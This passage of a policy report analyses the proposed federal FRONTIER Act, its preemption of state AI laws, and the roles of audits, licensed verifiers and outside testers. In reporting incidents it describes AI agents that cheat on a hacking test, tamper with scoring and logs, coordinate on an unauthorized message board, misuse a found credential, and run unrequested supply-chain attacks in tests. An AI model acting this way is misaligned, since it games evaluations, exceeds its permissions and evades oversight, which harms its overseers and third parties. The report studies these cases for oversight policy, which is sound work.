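The clause blocks state laws that impose "new substantive obligations," but the bill does not define "new." If the word means obligations created after the bill becomes law, SB 53 would survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, a state could enforce its own copy of the federal rules. The first reading conflicts with the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the clause targets. Congress should define "new" in the bill, since a court might give a summary little weight.

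The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower than the June draft's. It also drops the draft's three-year limit, so it would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

### The risk of a gap

In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that displacing state laws before federal rules are ready could leave a period when neither applies. The FRONTIER Act has this problem.

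| Duty | Last day of state enforcement | Start of the federal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | February 28, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports to a government office | February 28, 2027 | As late as August 28, 2027, when the reporting channel is due |
| Frameworks | February 28, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |

Companies would probably leave their frameworks online during that year, but neither state nor federal law would require them to follow those frameworks. Congress could prevent the gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement takes effect.

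Some companies would permanently lose duties because the state and federal size tests differ. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $700 million on AI over three years counts as large under California's test but is too small for the federal framework requirement. After preemption, it would not need a framework.

### Letting a federal report satisfy state law

California and New York already have a way to reduce duplicate filing without preemption. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal standard complies with the state's incident rules as long as it meets that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates state law.

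New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. California does not require the federal rule to provide for any report to the state.

The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably qualify in both states, because they cover more events and have a deadline at least as short. Even voluntary federal guidance can qualify if its standards are strict enough, so the states could accept a federal system before Congress passes a law. But neither state's provision covers frameworks, and New York's does not cover internal-use summaries. To avoid all duplication, the states would have to extend their provisions to those documents.

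### One national rule or several state laws

Dean Ball, who had earlier written much of the administration's AI plan, drafted a federal statute. In its findings, he argues for a national rule by citing fragmented safety practices, less innovation and weaker competition, which hurt start-ups and open-source developers most. Ball would have the federal government control developers' duties and let states regulate how people use AI.

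Once all three state laws are fully in effect, Birch will have to submit up to 12 internal-use summaries a year and might have to report a single incident to four state offices. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would send the Commerce Department four summaries a year and one report of that incident.

But the state laws are so similar that Birch could send nearly the same documents to each state. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a "de facto national compliance standard." Separate laws are therefore only a modest burden now, and the stronger argument for preemption is that future laws may conflict. For example, one state could require a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. California acted on a similar concern in SB 53, which overrides rules on catastrophic risk that its cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

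A federal agency would have more capacity than state regulators. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. New York can write rules, but its financial regulator may face practical and constitutional limits when it supervises software companies in California. Bullock argues that the government may need to regulate powerful AI within a few years and cannot build the necessary expertise in months.

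The case for state laws is that Congress has passed no reporting law, while three states enacted them in less than a year. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he accused many federal politicians of being "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. State laws also give Congress working examples, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from them. If a single federal rule had displaced SB 53 before New York finished its own law, Congress might not have had New York's 72-hour model to copy.

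Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, mainly because it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for reports and audits. But he thought the draft as a whole would do more harm than good, because its preemption reached far beyond the state laws it replaced.

Bullock's legal argument depends on the phrase "specifically regulating." He expects courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of certain meat, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots could be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its models. Bullock thinks the draft would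 almost certainly have preempted a Texas ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on children's use of chatbots, without replacing them.

He was more concerned about future laws. He argues that states regarded their first frontier laws as a foundation and would probably pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became clearer. Since Congress rarely passes AI legislation, the draft could have left the country with the rules of 2026 long after they stopped being adequate. Its preemption would have expired after three years, but it would still have blocked new state laws during the period that worried him most.

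Bullock also warned against rejecting the draft outright, because without a statute the executive branch would keep improvising, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic. He said that replacing state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports with federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise."

The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange, so it addresses much of his objection to the June draft's breadth. But it makes his other concern worse, because states could never again strengthen the reporting rules on their own, and the Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. Restoring the three-year limit would let states act if the federal rules became outdated and give Congress a deadline for revising them.

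## Company reports, audits and outside testing

When a developer files a report with the government, officials mostly learn what the developer chooses to tell them. They can learn more from the reports companies publish on their own models, from auditors who check whether companies follow their own rules, and from outside bodies that test models. Two leading developers have also pledged to let evaluators work inside their offices. The table compares these practices with filing under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

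| Practice | Who chooses the questions | What the assessor can see | Who sees the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress and the Under Secretary | What the company sends | The Under Secretary; the public in part | Fines and emergency orders |
| Company's own report | The company | Everything, since its own staff write it | The public | Customers and critics may react |
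| Compliance audit (Illinois from 2028; FRONTIER Act) | The law, but the company writes the rules it must follow | The records, staff and systems the auditor needs | The company; the public in part | Fines, if the audit reveals a violation |
| IVO assessment (FRONTIER Act) | The IVO, within federal rules | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Under Secretary and the company at the same time; the public in part | Recommendations, or referral for an emergency order |
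| UK AI Security Institute test | The institute | What the developer agrees to provide | The developer; the public if the institute publishes | Changes the developer chooses to make |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | The company and the evaluators, by agreement | Whatever they agree on | Whoever they agree on | Changes the developer chooses to make |

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later. The company added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

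OpenAI also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how its honeypot test related to training. A honeypot test gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave. If the test resembles situations from training, a good result may show only that the model learned to behave well in those situations.

Another revised passage concerns "verbalized metagaming," in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use, so OpenAI was right to disclose this behavior.

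Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security company, gives some of the card's figures. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for fairly serious misbehavior by Astra, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a login credential and used it to read private messages. Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks is low, but a million similar tasks a day would still produce more than 600 flags.

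In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, the danger that a model will secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic argued that the risk of its deployed models, mainly Claude Opus 4, causing a catastrophe in this way was very low but not negligible. It also published reviews by an internal team and by METR, which both broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Critics can challenge an argument like this step by step, which is harder to do with a list of scores. But Anthropic still chose which danger and models to examine and who would do the outside review.

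Researchers have found many company reports unconvincing. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about dangerous capabilities. He found that the results often looked high and that the companies usually did not explain why those results meant a model was safe. Developers' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers many subjects besides safety, so the fall is only indirect evidence about safety reports. Both studies predate most company reports written under California's SB 53.

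### Audits of a company's own rules

The FRONTIER Act would require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own framework. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would give the auditor access to unredacted versions of the company's public reports and to any records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These limits would protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence if the company later disputes a finding.

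The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, but would not judge whether the framework itself was adequate. Suppose Birch, an invented AI developer, promises in its framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons and to have a committee consider the results. If a model performs well enough on the test to cause alarm and the committee votes to release it anyway, the auditor could still truthfully report that Birch had complied.

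The bill gives existing large developers the same one-year deadline for publishing a framework and hiring an auditor. A company that did both on the last day would give its first auditor almost nothing to examine. Congress could fix this by scheduling the first audit one year after the framework takes effect.

The bill also contradicts itself about whether officials would see the whole audit report. It requires the company to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, and lets officials see only a redacted version on request. But a general rule in the same section requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Officials need the full text because a company's worst departures from its framework may be in the redacted passages.

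The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would, like federal ones, mainly check whether a company kept its promises, because the clause that DLA Piper (2026) quotes requires "an independent audit of compliance" with the part of the law on frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations," which suggests that auditors would judge how dangerous a model is. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

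Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," and the federal bill has similar wording. Auditors of frontier AI have no standards as settled as the detailed ones that the financial auditing profession developed over decades, so two competent firms could examine the same company in very different ways.

### Assessments by licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. They would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined an earlier finding. An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first.

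The company could impose security rules on an IVO only if the rules were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. This limit would be stricter than the one for compliance audits. The IVO would have to disclose any important restriction on what it could see.

Suppose Birch has become a very large developer, and its IVO submits a critical report on March 1, 2029.

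| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 15 | Birch tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation |
| March 22 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| March 31 | Birch sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |
| September 1 | The IVO submits its next report |

Section 5 of the bill does not expressly require Birch to carry out the recommendations. If Birch replied on March 15 that it planned to do nothing, the IVO could call the response inadequate, but Birch would have met its deadline. The bill's fines cover failures to hire an IVO, provide access or file documents, but not weak safeguards.

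If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer Birch for a possible emergency order. For lesser dangers, the bill relies mostly on publicity. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might cover these dangers, but the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may refer only to corrections in an IVO's own work. Congress could require a developer either to fix each serious deficiency or to persuade the Under Secretary that the IVO was wrong.

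The assessments might also start late. Existing very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take a client. Licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for granting a license, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. Even if the first IVO were licensed the day the rules came out, a developer that used all the time allowed might not receive its first report until about two years after enactment.

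### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

IVOs would have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan calls this the benchmark for IVO assessments. The bill gives no formula, but an IVO could compare expected values:

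p × L < B

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, L is the loss it would cause, and B is the model's expected benefit. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion loss, the expected loss is 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. If the expected benefit is $5 billion, the model passes.

The case for this standard is that useful technologies carry some risk, which regulators accept in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration approves cancer drugs that occasionally kill patients, because the drugs save many more. An IVO that ignored benefits might reject a model because a few criminals could misuse it, even if the model helped hospitals repair their software.

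One objection is that the standard compares releasing a model with having no model, rather than with releasing a safer version. Suppose a $50 million filter would cut the chance of catastrophe in the example from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent $1 billion in expected losses, 20 times its cost. But the model already meets the standard without the filter, so the company would not have to add it. British workplace safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks until further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. A similar duty in the bill would require companies to add safeguards that are cheap relative to the losses they prevent.

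The numbers are also very uncertain. In the example, the model has a $5 billion benefit and fails if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2.5 percent. Nobody can reliably tell a 2 percent chance of an unprecedented attack from a 3 percent chance, so the result could depend on which IVO made the estimate. The benefit estimate might come partly from the developer's own sales forecasts.

The risk of human extinction makes the problem worse. If an IVO valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 billion. That would be enough to fail a model that would easily pass if the IVO treated the chance as zero.

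Fairness is another concern because a model's benefits go largely to its developer and customers, while a catastrophe could kill people who never used it. A cancer patient, by contrast, accepts a drug's risk in return for its benefit. A 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion also has the same expected value as a certain loss of $2 billion, though a country could absorb the certain loss much more easily.

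The bill leaves room to address some of this. Its definition uses the word "outweigh," which does not require a simple comparison of averages. To get a license, each IVO must submit its methods with its application, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore insist that IVOs give extra weight to the largest disasters and publish the range of probabilities behind each conclusion.

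### When the assessed company pays

A very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Illinois has similar rules, according to McDermott. The bill has no such payment rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations.

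An assessor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please its client, because it wants the next contract. An IVO with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly bar an IVO from selling other services to a developer, though the Under Secretary's rules could.

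An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that audits are more accurate when auditors are randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to checks. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign the auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely say that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

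Catastrophic risk is much harder to measure than smoke, so rechecks would be less conclusive. But the FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to validate an IVO's findings. Congress could add a central fund that developers pay into and have the Under Secretary assign the IVOs.

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, making it harder for officials to see which ones matter.

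Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from almost all claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw that led to a $5 billion cyberattack and nobody was hurt, the businesses that lost money could not sue it. Some protection is reasonable, since no small firm could insure itself against a national disaster. But Congress could cap an IVO's liability and still allow claims for property damage when the IVO lied.

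### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, one of two bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a voluntary system in which the state designates expert auditors as IVOs, a term the federal bill also uses. The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 1, 2028, though, to publish the criteria for choosing IVOs.

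*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows an IVO to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must also remain free of the company's control. Each IVO must report yearly to the state on its methods, any changes to its funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to the information in its application.

The first version of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this protection, and under the final law, an audit that meets one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is a sensible compromise because careful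 developers can still show the audit to a jury, but no developer can secure legal protection just by hiring a lenient assessor.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

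An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law's summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired later may still be lenient.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would probably leave both California laws in place, because they regulate auditors and the clause concerns developers' duties. A federal IVO that also performed audits covered by AB 1405 might need both a federal license and California registration.

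### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models that developers agree to provide. It measures hacking ability with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to mean much, since it would amount to fewer than three tasks even if all 95 were expert ones.

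The institute also runs a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps. This measures whether a model can complete a long series of steps, which separate tasks do not measure. If a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each step and cannot retry, its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

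The institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Researchers gave Astra work in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

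OpenAI's own simulation had suggested that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, Sol, with fewer than half as many flags. Both results can be true, because OpenAI's figures came from tens of thousands of tasks, while the institute looked for one kind of attack with the filters off. But readers could reach opposite conclusions about which model was safer depending on whether they saw only the system card's comparison or only the institute's result, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose some of the tests.

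The UK AI Security Institute published the Astra result on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI released the system card. The institute had tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known the result earlier, but the first customers probably did not. The institute cannot stop a release. A developer could agree in advance to publish the institute's main findings in its system card, as some developers already do for outside tests.

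Private firms also test models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware, with no weaknesses planted for the model to find. Astra improved at most difficulty levels but solved none of the hardest challenges. Irregular thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security." The thanks do not discredit the results, but a firm that relies on developers for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A government institute also relies on developers' cooperation, but it does not depend on them for business.

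Outside testing can itself be dangerous. Willison writes that the British institute gave agents internet access in some tests with the developers' filters switched off, and some of the agents attacked real targets. On October 1, the institute described changes to its security. A law that gave more testers access to dangerous models should also set rules for how testers contain those models.

### What METR found inside OpenAI

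A company could describe the July attack on Hugging Face in a few lines on the FRONTIER Act's incident form, but investigators learned much more about it by reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research found. Agents taking a hacking test developed a way to cheat on all of it within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorized message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At least one refused to take part because it recognized another agent's actions as malicious.

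The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Hiding the solutions better might have been enough if the agents were after them, but if they were trying to learn how to fool the scorer, OpenAI also needs to examine why its training led them to pursue high scores so strongly.

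The investigation had serious limits. According to the opening of the report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. To read all the messages and files, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day, even if all three had worked every day. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

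A commenter on the report's LessWrong version criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give outsiders the kind of access air-crash investigators have, and wanted Congress to consider requiring it after severe incidents. METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

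Under a little-noticed provision of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to obtain an extra IVO assessment after a critical safety incident, and the IVO would have a legal right to records, systems and staff. But the power would not cover smaller developers such as Alder, the invented research company with almost no customers. An IVO might also have to investigate a failure it had missed in an earlier report. Congress could extend the power to every frontier developer and require each investigation to be done by an IVO that did not write the earlier report.

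### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

METR's investigators arrived after the damage had occurred, but evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice a problem sooner and watch models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators on September 12, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

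The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They are government employees with legal authority, and they can enter a control room without an invitation. The commission moves them to other plants after some years so that they don't become too close to the staff. An evaluator at an AI company, by contrast, has only the access the company grants, and the company can withdraw it after an embarrassing report.

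The terms of these agreements will therefore matter more than whether an outside evaluator is present. An embedded evaluator who could read the logs might have questioned OpenAI's decision to continue testing after the June 27 alert, while one who saw only finished reports would have learned of the attack when everyone else did. A strong agreement would let evaluators choose what to examine, warn a government agency directly about serious dangers, and publish a statement if the company cut off their access.

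On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House accord with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and largely concerns measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president but would not necessarily break any law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could still act against a company that falsely advertised its audits.

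One advantage of the accord over Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act is that companies can start hiring auditors immediately. These early audits could help auditors develop methods before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. But a company that signs a voluntary accord can still choose a friendly auditor and limit what the audit covers.
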